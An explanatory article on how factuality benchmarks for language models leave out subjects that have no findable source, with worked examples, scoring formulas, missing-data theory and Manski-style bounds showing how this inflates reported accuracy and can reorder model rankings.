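# Source-selection bias in factuality evaluation: scoring language models only on subjects that can be looked up

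## How factual accuracy is scored and where sources enter

Factuality evaluation measures how often a language model's statements about the world are correct. The model answers a set of questions, a checker compares the answers with a source outside the model, and the result is a percentage. The source is usually a document, such as an encyclopedia article, a news page or a handful of search results.

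Suppose someone asks a model to describe Marie Curie and a village doctor whom no web page mentions. The model answers that Curie came from Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes, and that the doctor trained in Lyon and retired in 2019. A checker can quickly confirm the claims about Curie but finds nothing about the doctor, so the answer about the doctor gets no grade, whether it is right, half right or invented. An accuracy figure built this way covers only Curie and people like her. It may also overstate the model's overall accuracy, because the training data contained a great deal about Curie and probably nothing about the doctor. *Source-selection bias* is the error of treating such a figure as the model's accuracy on everything people ask.

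A question's *subject* is the person, place, thing or topic it is about. A *usable source* is a document that the evaluation can find, open and accept as evidence. Curie is a *documented subject* because she has at least one usable source, and the doctor, who has none, is an *undocumented subject*. These labels depend partly on the evaluation's rules. If a local newspaper once profiled the doctor, he is documented in an evaluation that accepts newspapers but undocumented in one that accepts only Wikipedia. *Coverage* is the share of sampled subjects that have a usable source.

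### Short questions with a stored answer

The simplest format is a quiz. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). A human trainer wrote each question and its answer, and linked a web page supporting the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. The team kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites.

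A grading model compares each answer with the stored one and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. "Not attempted" is the mark for *abstention*, where a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. SimpleQA's headline number is the harmonic mean of the percentage correct among all questions and the percentage correct among those attempted. In the 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% of all questions right but 44.5% of those it attempted, because it left 35% unanswered. GPT-4o attempted nearly every question, so both its percentages were about 38%.

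The format is still in use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA down to 1,000 cleaner questions and gave numerical answers a tolerance. For example, any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022 now counts as correct. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, lists this version among its factuality tests.

In a quiz, the trainer needs a document to write each question, but scoring a model's response afterwards requires only the stored answer. A table of results therefore doesn't show which questions nobody could write because there was no document to draw on.

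### Long answers split into claims

A request such as "tell me about this person" has no single stored answer. To score long answers, evaluators break them into claims, retrieve evidence, and check each claim against that evidence. This procedure goes back to FActScore, a 2023 test of model-written biographies, and *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as the general method.

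Take an invented geologist, Ilse Brandt, and suppose that a model writes this about her:

> Ilse Brandt was a Swiss geologist, born in Bern in 1921. She studied at the University of Zurich, mapped glaciers in Greenland and later taught at the University of Oslo. She had two daughters, played the cello and spoke fluent Danish.

A language model decomposes the text into *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information. Each claim has to make sense alone, so "she studied at the University of Zurich" becomes "Ilse Brandt studied at the University of Zurich". Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that FActScore's method left pronouns in place and produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which makes a poor search query. Their method, VeriScore, gives the extracting model the neighbouring sentences as context. It also skips advice, opinion and fiction,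 which no document could confirm. It extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from stories that GPT-4 wrote, compared with 2.31 from GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books.

Next the evaluator retrieves evidence. Some evaluators search once for the subject's name and check every claim against the results. VeriScore instead searches Google for each claim separately and keeps up to ten results per search. Suppose the search for Brandt finds a short encyclopedia entry and a university obituary.

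Finally a judge, usually another language model, reads each claim beside the evidence and gives a verdict.

| Atomic claim about Brandt | What the evidence contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She was Swiss | Encyclopedia: "Swiss geologist" | Supported |
| She was a geologist | Encyclopedia: "Swiss geologist" | Supported |
| Her birthplace was Bern | Encyclopedia: Bern | Supported |
| Her birth year was 1921 | Both documents: 1923 | Refuted |
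| She studied at the University of Zurich | Obituary: doctorate from Zurich | Supported |
| She mapped glaciers in Greenland | Both documents: Greenland surveys | Supported |
| She taught at the University of Oslo | Obituary: lecturer in Oslo | Supported |
| She had two daughters | Nothing | Unsettled |
| She played the cello | Nothing | Unsettled |
| She spoke fluent Danish | Nothing | Unsettled |

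A claim is *supported* if the evidence states it, *refuted* if the evidence contradicts it, and *unsettled* if the evidence does neither. Papers also call the last verdict "insufficient", "inconclusive", "unverifiable" or "not enough information". *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) instructs its judge to mark a claim as supported only if it matches the evidence in person, relation, value and period, and as contradicted only if the evidence supports an incompatible value or the claim's negation. Song and colleagues count a claim with several parts as supported only if the evidence supports every part, and as refuted if the evidence contradicts any part. If search results conflict over a part, they call the claim inconclusive.

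Some evaluators skip the search for evidence on certain claims. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes one that accepts the judging model's own verdict whenever the model's confidence passes 0.995. Zheng and colleagues' system also skips the search for groups of claims that it rates as high-confidence. This saves money, but judging models are lenient without documents. When Zheng and colleagues tested judging models without search, Qwen3-8B accepted about 89% of the claims that the reference labels marked unsupported. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% on one dataset and 42% on another, which humans had labelled. These rates show that a model's memory is a poor substitute for a missing source, though I would not read them as pure error, since "unsupported" in such labels can cover true claims that nobody managed to document.

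### Two scores from the same verdicts

Let *s*, *r* and *u* be the numbers of supported, refuted and unsettled claims, and let *N* = *s* + *r* + *u* be the total. Two scores are in common use:

- **Supported rate** = *s* / *N*
- **Settled precision** = *s* / (*s* + *r*)

Brandt's biography has 10 claims, of which 6 are supported, 1 is refuted and 3 are unsettled. Its supported rate is 6/10, or 60%, and its settled precision is 6/7, or 86%. The scores differ only in how they count the three unsettled claims, about the daughters, the cello and the Danish. The supported rate gives these claims no credit, as if they were false. Settled precision excludes them, which amounts to assuming that they are true as often as the settled claims. Settled precision equals supported rate / (1 − *u*/*N*), where *u* of the *N* claims are unsettled, so the gap between the scores widens as the unsettled share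 grows.

Real answers can show a wider gap than Brandt's. Song and colleagues asked human annotators to check 320 claims from model answers against search results. They found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive, which gives a supported rate of 55% and a settled precision of 95%. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class. Readers cannot tell from the merged score whether a model makes false claims or undocumented ones.

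Papers also use the word "precision" for different measures. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as supported claims divided by all claims, which is the supported rate. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) uses it for settled precision and calls the supported rate the "true rate". Two papers could therefore correctly report a precision of 60% and of 86% for the same biography of Brandt. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* describes another variant, which removes irrelevant claims from the total before dividing but keeps the unsupported ones.

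Evaluators usually score each answer and then average the scores, so the choice of formula determines how the village doctor's biography affects the average. If the evidence settles none of the claims about him, the biography's supported rate is 0%, which lowers the average even if every claim is true. Its settled precision is 0/0, which is undefined, so the biography is left out of the average without anyone having decided to exclude it.

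Neither score penalises a model for saying very little. Many evaluators therefore combine the supported rate with a measure of recall, min(1, *s*/*K*), where *K* is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. With *K* = 20, the value that Amatya and colleagues used for one of their long-form tests, Brandt's biography has a recall of 30%, and the harmonic mean of its recall and supported rate is 40%. The problem of sources remains, because recall also counts only supported claims and so excludes true claims that are undocumented.

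### True and supported are different properties

A verdict of "supported" describes the relation between a claim and some text. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a test for this relation in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A claim *s* passes against a source *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A Wikipedia paragraph gives his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) but not his age. The claim still passes because the reader can do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left open whether the paragraph is right, treating source quality as a separate matter.

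A claim can therefore be supported but false, if the source is wrong, or true but unsupported. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a true but unsupported claim. A model wrote that Zamfir Arbore worked on the staff of *Românul*, and annotators marked the claim as not supported because Arbore's Wikipedia page does not mention it, although the page about *Românul* does.

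Sources also disagree. Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve, so the answer scored as correct depends on which source the checker uses. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out that factuality needs an authority outside the model, which can be hard to define. They reserve the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, so a model that faithfully repeats an error from its training data is not hallucinating, even though its claim is false.

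### Where missing sources remove material

Evaluations can lose undocumented material when somebody chooses the subjects, when the evaluator retrieves evidence, and when the judge gives a verdict.

**Choosing subjects.** A designer who requires a document for every subject will leave out people who have none, such as a village doctor. This is *subject-level exclusion*, the removal of a whole subject from the score because it has no usable source. It is the hardest kind of exclusion to notice because the finished benchmark doesn't show who was left out. Nobody can work out the coverage afterwards unless the designer recorded how many candidates were rejected for lack of a source.

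Retrieval may find no usable evidence for a subject on the list. There may be no document about it, the search engine may rank the document too low, or the rules may forbid the only website that has it. If the evaluator then drops the subject, this is again subject-level exclusion, but it can now be counted because the subject was on the list.

Retrieval can also miss some of the relevant evidence. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) check each subject against its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. Using a sample of 100 subjects, they estimated that a 20-document collection held 55% of the information in a 50-document collection and 41% of the information in a 200-document collection. Some claims therefore remain unsettled only because the search stopped early.

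**Judging claims.** The documents on Brandt exist, but they do not mention a cello. An evaluator can leave the cello claim out of the calculation (*claim-level exclusion*) or label it "unsupported", which keeps it in the total as an error. Only the second method lowers a model's score for stating something true but undocumented.

Some of the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators could not settle, though, were too vague for more documents to help. One referred to "a systematic review" of nicotine research without identifying the review.

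### Availability bias is a separate problem

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar-sounding term, *availability bias*, to mean that a test reveals a model's knowledge only on topics that the experimenter knew about and wrote questions for. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, turned out to hold a good deal of knowledge about art periods and hobbies that existing databases of facts do not cover. The term is borrowed from the "availability heuristic" of the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind (summarised in *Anchors in the Machine*, 2025).

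Removing availability bias, which comes from what the experimenter thinks to ask, does not remove source-selection bias, which comes from what documents are available, or vice versa. Hu and colleagues address the first by letting the model choose the topics: they ask it about one subject, then about the things named in its answer, and so on. But they check the results by searching the web, and they state that they assess precision only within what the web can return.

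Giordano and Razniewski also select subjects that can be looked up. They ask models to tell everything they know about a subject instead of answering fixed questions, but their main list of subjects comes from Wikipedia articles of at least 2,000 characters whose entries in Wikidata, a linked database, hold at least 10 statements. A language model then rates each candidate for how much factual content it offers and how well it would serve as ground truth. Candidates with low scores are removed, and the village doctor would fail at every stage of this selection.

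A researcher could test a model's accuracy without any published documents. They could write a fixed list of twenty questions for village doctors, put them to the model, and then telephone each doctor for the answers. The test would still miss whatever the researcher had not thought to ask.

The term "availability bias" is not used consistently. Saeed and Razniewski, for example, also treat a high share of unverifiable claims as a sign of it. But that share depends on how many of the claims the available evidence covers, and it would be just as high if the experimenter had thought of every possible question.

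## What leaving out undocumented subjects does to an accuracy estimate

An evaluator might ask a model one question about each of 100 people and find a usable source for 70 of them. If the model answered 63 of those 70 questions correctly, the evaluator would report an accuracy of 90%. If someone then telephoned the other 30 people and learned that the model was right about 18 of them, its accuracy over the whole sample would be 81%, 9 points lower than reported.

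The general formula needs coverage *c*, accuracy on documented subjects *A*₁ and accuracy on undocumented subjects *A*₀. The *target population* is the full set of subjects or questions that an accuracy figure should describe. Accuracy over that population is a weighted average:

> True accuracy = *cA*₁ + (1 − *c*)*A*₀

An evaluator who drops the undocumented subjects reports *A*₁. Subtracting the true accuracy gives the bias:

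> Bias = *A*₁ − [*cA*₁ + (1 − *c*)*A*₀] = (1 − *c*)(*A*₁ − *A*₀)

The bias is the share of subjects left out multiplied by the accuracy gap between documented and undocumented subjects. In the example, *c* = 0.7, *A*₁ = 0.9 and *A*₀ = 0.6, so the bias is (1 − 0.7) × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.09, or 9 percentage points. With the same gap, it would be 1.5 points at 95% coverage and 18 points at 40%.

Coverage and accuracy have to be measured over the same population. If users ask 95% of their questions about the 70 documented people, *c* is 0.95 for accuracy per question, which gives a bias of 1.5 points, but still 0.7 for accuracy per person, which gives a bias of 9 points.

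The bias also depends on which sources the evaluator accepts. Suppose that 20 of the 70 documented people appear only in newspapers, and that the model was right about 16 of them. An evaluator who accepts only Wikipedia would keep the other 50 people, find that the model was right about 47 of them, and report 94% accuracy. The accuracy gap between the people kept and those left out is now smaller (94% against 68%), but the bias has grown to 13 points because half the sample is left out.

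### The same bias as a covariance

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an equivalent formula for any average based on part of a population. Let *D* be 1 for a documented subject and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy on documented subjects is E[*DY*]/E[*D*], so

> Bias = E[*DY*]/E[*D*] − E[*Y*] = Cov(*D*, *Y*)/*c*

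In the example, the covariance is 0.63 − 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.063, and dividing by 0.7 gives 0.09 again. The formula holds exactly, whatever the reason some subjects lack a source. It also works when *Y* is a fraction, such as the share of true claims in a biography. The reported figure is too high whenever documentation and correctness are positively correlated. Meng assumes that the recorded values are right, so a grader's mistakes are an additional source of error.

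Meng also splits the bias into the correlation between *D* and *Y*, the standard deviation of *Y*, and a factor √((1 − *c*)/*c*) for the missing share. None of the three shrinks when an evaluator adds more questions of the same kind. In Meng's example, the 2016 US presidential election, the correlation between voting for Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey was only about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate than a simple random sample of about 400.

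The correlation in the 100-person example is about 0.35, which is far worse. The mean squared error of a benchmark with a 9-point bias never falls below that of a random sample of 19 questions with every answer checked (0.81 × 0.19 / 0.09² = 19), however large the benchmark grows.

### Dropping subjects and marking them wrong

The bias formula applies when the evaluator removes undocumented subjects. An evaluator who keeps them but counts every unsupported answer as an error gets a figure that is too low:

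| Treatment of the 30 undocumented people | Reported accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 63/70 = 90% | 9 points too high |
| Count every answer about them as wrong | 63/100 = 63% | 18 points too low |
| Telephone them and grade the answers | 81/100 = 81% | None |

Leaving out undocumented subjects can raise an accuracy estimate, and incomplete evidence about documented subjects can lower it, so the two errors can offset each other. Suppose a model writes biographies, 90% of its claims about documented people are true, and the evidence supports only 90% of those true claims. The supported rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. If the model's accuracy across all people is also 81%, the estimate is correct by accident, and better evidence on the documented people would push it above the true figure.

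### Why documented subjects are usually easier

An encyclopedia article about Marie Curie makes a model more likely to be right about her, because the article can be in the model's training data and in the search results it reads before answering. The article also makes her more likely to be in the test, because it can give someone the idea for a question and give the grader evidence to check the answer. Documentation therefore increases both accuracy and the chance of inclusion, which is why *A*₁ usually exceeds *A*₀.

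The link through training has the most direct explanation. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on facts that appear rarely in training data. Training adjusts a model's parameters a little for each piece of text, so a common fact produces many adjustments in the same direction, while a rare fact produces only a few, which later text can overwrite. The model then tends to give a typical answer. For example, if asked about a particular person born in eighteenth-century France, it may answer that the person was a peasant. Such a guess will usually be less reliable than a memory of the person, but it may be right, so *A*₀ need not be close to zero.

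Search can widen the gap. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, asked models questions about law, research, medicine and coding and told them to cite sources. Turning on web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%. Outside coding, a claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source did not exist or did not contain it, so these rates measure sourcing as well as truth. Search offers no such help with a village doctor who appears on no web page. If it raised accuracy from 90% to 97% on documented subjects and left it at 60% on the others, true accuracy in the example would rise from 81% to about 86%, but the bias would also rise, from 9 to 11 points. (A fruitless search might instead prompt the model to say that it does not know, which would change the calculation.)

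Question writers add to the effect by favouring well-documented subjects. Badhe and colleagues observe that many standard benchmarks draw on human exams and Wikipedia trivia, so local history and specialised technical knowledge rarely appear in them. Fan and colleagues note that tests of long answers also tend to use topics with extensive web coverage. On one such test, LongFact, GPT-5 models have a hallucination rate of around 1% even without browsing.

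All this makes a positive gap likely but does not give its size, which requires grading answers about obscure subjects too.

### When the bias is zero or negative

The bias is zero if every subject has a source or if the model is equally accurate on both groups. It is negative, so that the reported figure is too low, if the model does better on undocumented subjects. One way for this to happen is abstention, although the result depends on how the evaluator counts it. Suppose that another model answers all 70 questions about documented people but only 10 of the 30 about undocumented people:

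| | Documented | Undocumented | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63 | 9 | 72 |
| Wrong | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Declined | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 90% | 30% | 72% |
| Correct, as a share of attempted questions | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 3% | 8% |

Leaving out the undocumented people overstates the share of questions answered correctly by 18 points and the error rate by 2 points (10% instead of 8%). It does not change accuracy among attempted questions.

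Real models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of linked facts, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.80% of the subjects correctly. But Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%, so Llama described 30.00% of the subjects incorrectly and Gemma 58.67%. Of the questions they attempted, Llama answered about 56% correctly and Gemma about 40%.

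Models do not always abstain where it would help most. Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and research papers with real but obscure ones, such as works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the invented items. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure real one often has some, which makes the model more likely to guess. If they are right, a model may decline to describe a doctor who appears nowhere online but invent a career for one mentioned twice in a local newspaper.

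A response that abstains can also contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test with questions about things that do not exist, includes a manual check of 64 abstaining responses, 35.9% of which still made specific factual claims about related concepts. A grader who marks the whole response "not attempted" never checks those claims.

A model may also make more mistakes about famous subjects because it writes more about them. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at different lengths. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They attribute most of the fall to the model running out of reliable knowledge. Early mistakes did not seem to cause later ones. When the researchers planted a false statement in the first sentence, 91.2% of the claims in later sentences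 were supported, compared with 90.8% without it. So a model that writes 500 words about Curie and two cautious sentences about the doctor could be more precise about the doctor. But a fall of 4 points would offset only a small gap in precision between the two subjects, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether models write more about famous people.

In some tasks rarity may hardly matter. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked models to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between how common a concept was in such summaries and how often the models invented a code for it was −0.039. This is weak evidence about source-selection bias, because every concept in the study was documented in an official entry. A linear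 correlation can also miss a real relationship when a few concepts are far more common than the rest. Still, the result suggests that a model can be unreliable on common subjects too, especially when the answer is an arbitrary string of digits.

The questions may also differ in difficulty. If a designer asks for the exact date of a minor event in Curie's life but only for the doctor's profession, the model could easily do better on the doctor.

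### How rankings can change

A bias that was the same for every model would leave their ranking intact. Since coverage is the same when all models face the same subjects, this requires the gap *A*₁ − *A*₀ to be the same for every model. Here are two models for which it is not, with coverage at 70%:

| | Documented subjects | Undocumented subjects | All subjects | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 92% | 40% | 76.4% | 15.6 points |
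| Model Y | 88% | 70% | 82.6% | 5.4 points |

On a leaderboard restricted to documented subjects, X leads by 4 points, although Y is better overall by 6.2. In this example, X's 4-point lead on documented subjects offsets its 30-point deficit on the others when coverage is about 88%, so Y is better overall whenever coverage is lower than that.

The numbers are invented, but models plausibly have different gaps. One developer may train a model to guess when unsure, while another trains it to abstain. If both choose between versions of their models by the score on documented subjects, neither has much reason to notice changes in *A*₀.

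### Missing at random and missing not at random

The grades for undocumented subjects are missing data, and statisticians have long studied when it is safe to ignore missing data. Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, remarked that most articles on the problem simply ignored whatever had caused the values to be missing. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, then worked out the conditions that justify ignoring the cause. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, set out the three categories that grew out of Rubin's work. For grades, they mean the following:

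- **Missing completely at random:** whether a grade is missing has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct. An example is a computer fault that deletes 30% of the grades by chance.
- **Missing at random:** whether a grade is missing may depend on information that the evaluator does have, such as the subject's occupation, but not on correctness once that information is taken into account.
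- **Missing not at random:** correct and incorrect answers differ in how likely their grades are to be missing, even among subjects who look the same in the evaluator's records.

The term "missing at random" is confusing because it can describe data that are missing in a very uneven pattern. Seaman, Galati and colleagues found in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (2013) that even statisticians had used the term inconsistently.

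Suppose the example is scaled up to 1,000 people, 600 politicians and 400 doctors. The evaluator finds sources for 560 politicians and 140 doctors, and the model is right about 95% of the documented politicians and 70% of the documented doctors. That is 630 correct answers out of 700, or 90% as before. If grades are missing at random given occupation, the model also scores 95% on the undocumented politicians and 70% on the undocumented doctors. Weighting each occupation by its share of the 1,000 people then gives an overall accuracy of 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. But if true accuracy is 81%, as in the original example, this adjustment removes only 5 of the 9 points of bias. In that case the grades are missing not at random, because the model does worse on undocumented people than on documented people with the same occupation.

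Recording more about each subject would help, especially how much text exists about them, because this affects both the model's accuracy and whether the subject is included in the evaluation. It would not help with people about whom nobody has written anything, because the evaluator has no documented people with equally little text to compare them with.

### Why the grades cannot settle the matter

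The evaluator's records for the 1,000 people contain 630 correct answers, 70 incorrect answers and 300 ungraded answers. The adjustment for occupation implies that 220 of the ungraded answers were correct, but the records would look the same if only 180 were.

Molenberghs and colleagues proved a general version of this. They take any statistical model in which data are missing not at random, keep everything it implies about the observed values, and replace its predictions for the missing values with those that follow from missing at random. The new model fits the observed data exactly as well, although the two disagree about the missing values. A researcher can test one kind of missingness against the other only by assuming a particular family of models, and the observed data cannot fully confirm that assumption. Medical researchers face the same difficulty with verification bias, which arises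 when only some patients receive the definitive test. In *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) likewise conclude that researchers cannot tell from the data alone why results are missing.

A larger benchmark does not help, because it adds missing grades along with new ones. The evaluator needs either information from outside the records, for example from telephoning a random sample of the 300 undocumented subjects, or an assumption about the missing grades. The economist Charles Manski considers "missing at random" a poor default assumption. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), he writes that it is rarely credible for observational data, though it is credible in an ideal randomised experiment. The same distinction applies to grading. If an evaluator can check only 700 answers and chooses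 them at random, the other 300 grades are missing at random by design, but nothing guarantees this if the evaluator checks the 700 that happen to have a source.

### Bounds on the true accuracy

An evaluator can still say something about overall accuracy without any assumption about the missing grades. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives the range of values that the data allow. True accuracy is *cA*₁ + (1 − *c*)*A*₀, and the evaluator knows everything in this expression except *A*₀. Like any accuracy, *A*₀ must lie between 0 and 1, and substituting those two values gives the *bounds*:

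> *cA*₁ ≤ true accuracy ≤ *cA*₁ + (1 − *c*)

With *c* = 0.7 and *A*₁ = 0.9, true accuracy lies between 63% and 93%. The width of this range is 1 − *c*, the share of grades that are missing. Every value in the range is possible, so narrowing it requires more data or an assumption. A finite sample also adds sampling error at both ends.

The reported 90% is near the top of this range, so it could be too high by as much as 27 points but too low by at most 3. Any high score from a test with incomplete coverage has a similar asymmetry, because a model that gets 90% on documented subjects can do only slightly better on the rest but could do much worse.

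The lower bound of 63% is also the model's score if the evaluator counts every undocumented answer as wrong. The method also works for unsettled claims. If the evidence on Ilse Brandt is right, between 60% and 90% of the claims in her biography are true. The supported rate is the lower bound, and the settled precision of 86% is near the upper bound.

Without assumptions about accuracy on undocumented subjects, a leaderboard lead on documented subjects guarantees a lead overall only if it exceeds (1 − *c*)/*c*, where *c* is the share of subjects that are documented. This threshold is about 5 points at 95% coverage, but at 70% it is 43 points, far more than the 4 points by which X beat Y.

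Manski argues that a wide range accurately reflects how little the data show. According to him, the statistician William Cochran proposed a related worst-case calculation for surveys with Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey in 1954, but by 1977 thought that the resulting errors were too large to be useful. Manski's answer is that researchers can narrow the range with assumptions that they state openly. For instance, an evaluator who accepts the common-cause argument may assume that *A*₀ is no higher than *A*₁, which lowers the top of the range from 93% to 90%. One who also believes that the model gets at least half of the undocumented subjects right can raise the bottom from 63% to 78%. Assuming that *A*₀ equals *A*₁ gives a single figure of 90%, but this is the strongest of these assumptions and the hardest to defend. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a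 trade-off that Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

### The defence that the question is narrower

A benchmark designer can reply that *A*₁ is meant to measure accuracy only on documented subjects, which requires no guess about the others. Someone who uses a model only to write about Nobel laureates needs *A*₁ rather than an average that includes village doctors. A developer can also use *A*₁ to learn whether a new version is better or worse on the subjects in the test. On this view there is no bias, because the target population is the documented subjects and coverage is 100% by definition.

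This defence is sound within limits. Manski criticises economists for similarly replacing a question that matters for policy with a narrower one that their data can answer precisely. He quotes Tukey's preference for "an approximate answer to the right question" over an exact answer to the wrong one. But his objection depends on the narrower question being of no real interest, and accuracy on documented subjects clearly interests many people.

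It is a mistake to describe a model as 90% accurate because it scored 90% on people who have a Wikipedia article. Badhe and colleagues call this a universal claim with only partial evidence. The difference matters to users because they often ask a model about things they cannot easily check. If a professional evaluator with a search engine could find nothing about a subject, an ordinary user is unlikely to catch the model's mistakes about it.

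## How benchmarks choose their subjects and report what they exclude

A score on documented subjects is useful to readers who know which subjects count as documented, and this depends on the benchmark's selection rules. Seven benchmarks released between 2023 and 2026 all required a source for every subject or question. Only two of the seven report how many candidates were dropped, and only one shows how filtering by source changed a model's score.

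Benchmark builders can count the subjects they reject when they work through a database of names, but not when they write questions from documents, because they never see the subjects that have no document.

### Sampling from a database of names

Min and colleagues built FActScore, the 2023 test of model-written biographies, from Wikidata's entries for people. They kept only people with a Wikipedia page, sorted them into 20 groups by fame and world region, and sampled 183 people evenly across the groups. They measured fame by how often the person occurs in Wikipedia or how many views the person's page gets, whichever was larger. Even people in the least famous groups, who score below 100 on this measure, have a Wikipedia page. Min and colleagues do not report how many people in Wikidata lack one.

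Each model received the request "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. Annotators checked the claims in each answer against English Wikipedia. The score is an average of supported rates, but only over the biographies that the model agreed to write:

> FActScore = E[supported claims / all claims | the model responds]

Min and colleagues' figures also allow a second average, in which each refusal counts as zero:

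| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI (with web search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Average with refusals as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

ChatGPT leads InstructGPT by about 16 points on the official score and by about 8 on the other. Neither figure is the correct one, because the second treats refusals as false statements and the first leaves out the people a model refuses to answer about, who are probably the more obscure ones. For this reason, Min and colleagues recommend reporting the share of refusals beside the score.

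They applied the same rule to human writers. They found no human-written biography for 11% of a second set of 500 people, and counted these as if a human had declined to answer. The human score in their ranking is therefore also an average over only those people whom somebody had already written about.

The study's best-known result is that accuracy fell with rarity. ChatGPT's score dropped from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the rarest, and PerplexityAI's fell by half even though it could search the web. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores themselves are only of historical interest. But the result shows that accuracy can vary widely among subjects that all have a usable source, so it is risky to assume that it doesn't vary further among subjects that lack one.

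Part of the fall could come from the evidence rather than the models. A rare person's Wikipedia page is usually short, so it omits more true facts, and a model that states them is marked wrong. To test this, Min and colleagues took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about rare people, searched the whole web for them, and confirmed 3. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Wikipedia did not mention but Google Books listed.

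If the web could confirm 10% of all unsupported claims about the rarest people, their score would rise from 16% to about 24%, still far below 80%. Because the sample had only 30 claims, the share the web could confirm might plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%, but even 27% would raise the score only to about 39%. Some of the other 27 claims may also be true but not recorded on any web page, so the check gives only a minimum for the share that is true. Still, it suggests that the encyclopedia's thin coverage explains only a modest part of the fall.

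Annotators sometimes had to interpret the absence of a claim from Wikipedia. Of 30 PerplexityAI claims they marked as unsupported, 13 conflicted with a specific sentence, and another 7 were claims that Wikipedia would probably have mentioned if they were true, such as a film role missing from an actress's page. Inferring that a missing claim is false is reasonable for a famous actress with a long page, but weaker for another of the study's examples, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity, because an encyclopedia could easily omit that.

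*KGHaluBench* also starts from Wikidata, which held roughly 118 million entries in August 2025. Its program draws entries at random and skips any that is not of an approved type, has fewer than three usable facts, or is missing a popularity statistic. These statistics include the length and page views of the subject's encyclopedia article, so an entry without an article is presumably skipped. The method description does not include the number of skipped entries, although the program could easily count them.

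Unlike most of the papers, *KGHaluBench* lists its dependence on Wikidata as a limitation. It adds that Wikidata under-represents marginalised topics and subjects from outside the English-speaking world, but does not estimate how this affects scores. To make runs that drew obscure entries comparable with runs that drew famous ones, the benchmark multiplies a model's accuracy by the ratio of the drawn questions' estimated difficulty to the average difficulty. This adjustment cannot correct for entries that the program skipped, because they never receive a difficulty estimate.

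### Writing questions from documents

SimpleQA's trainers could write about anything they liked, but Wei and colleagues required sources from two websites, so a subject covered only by one reliable local newspaper would fail. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, or 81%. The main text does not say how many questions the two-website rule removed. Wei and colleagues name the short-answer format as the main limitation. (Second-hand accounts can get such details wrong. Bang and colleagues, in their description of SimpleQA, write that language models generated the questions.)

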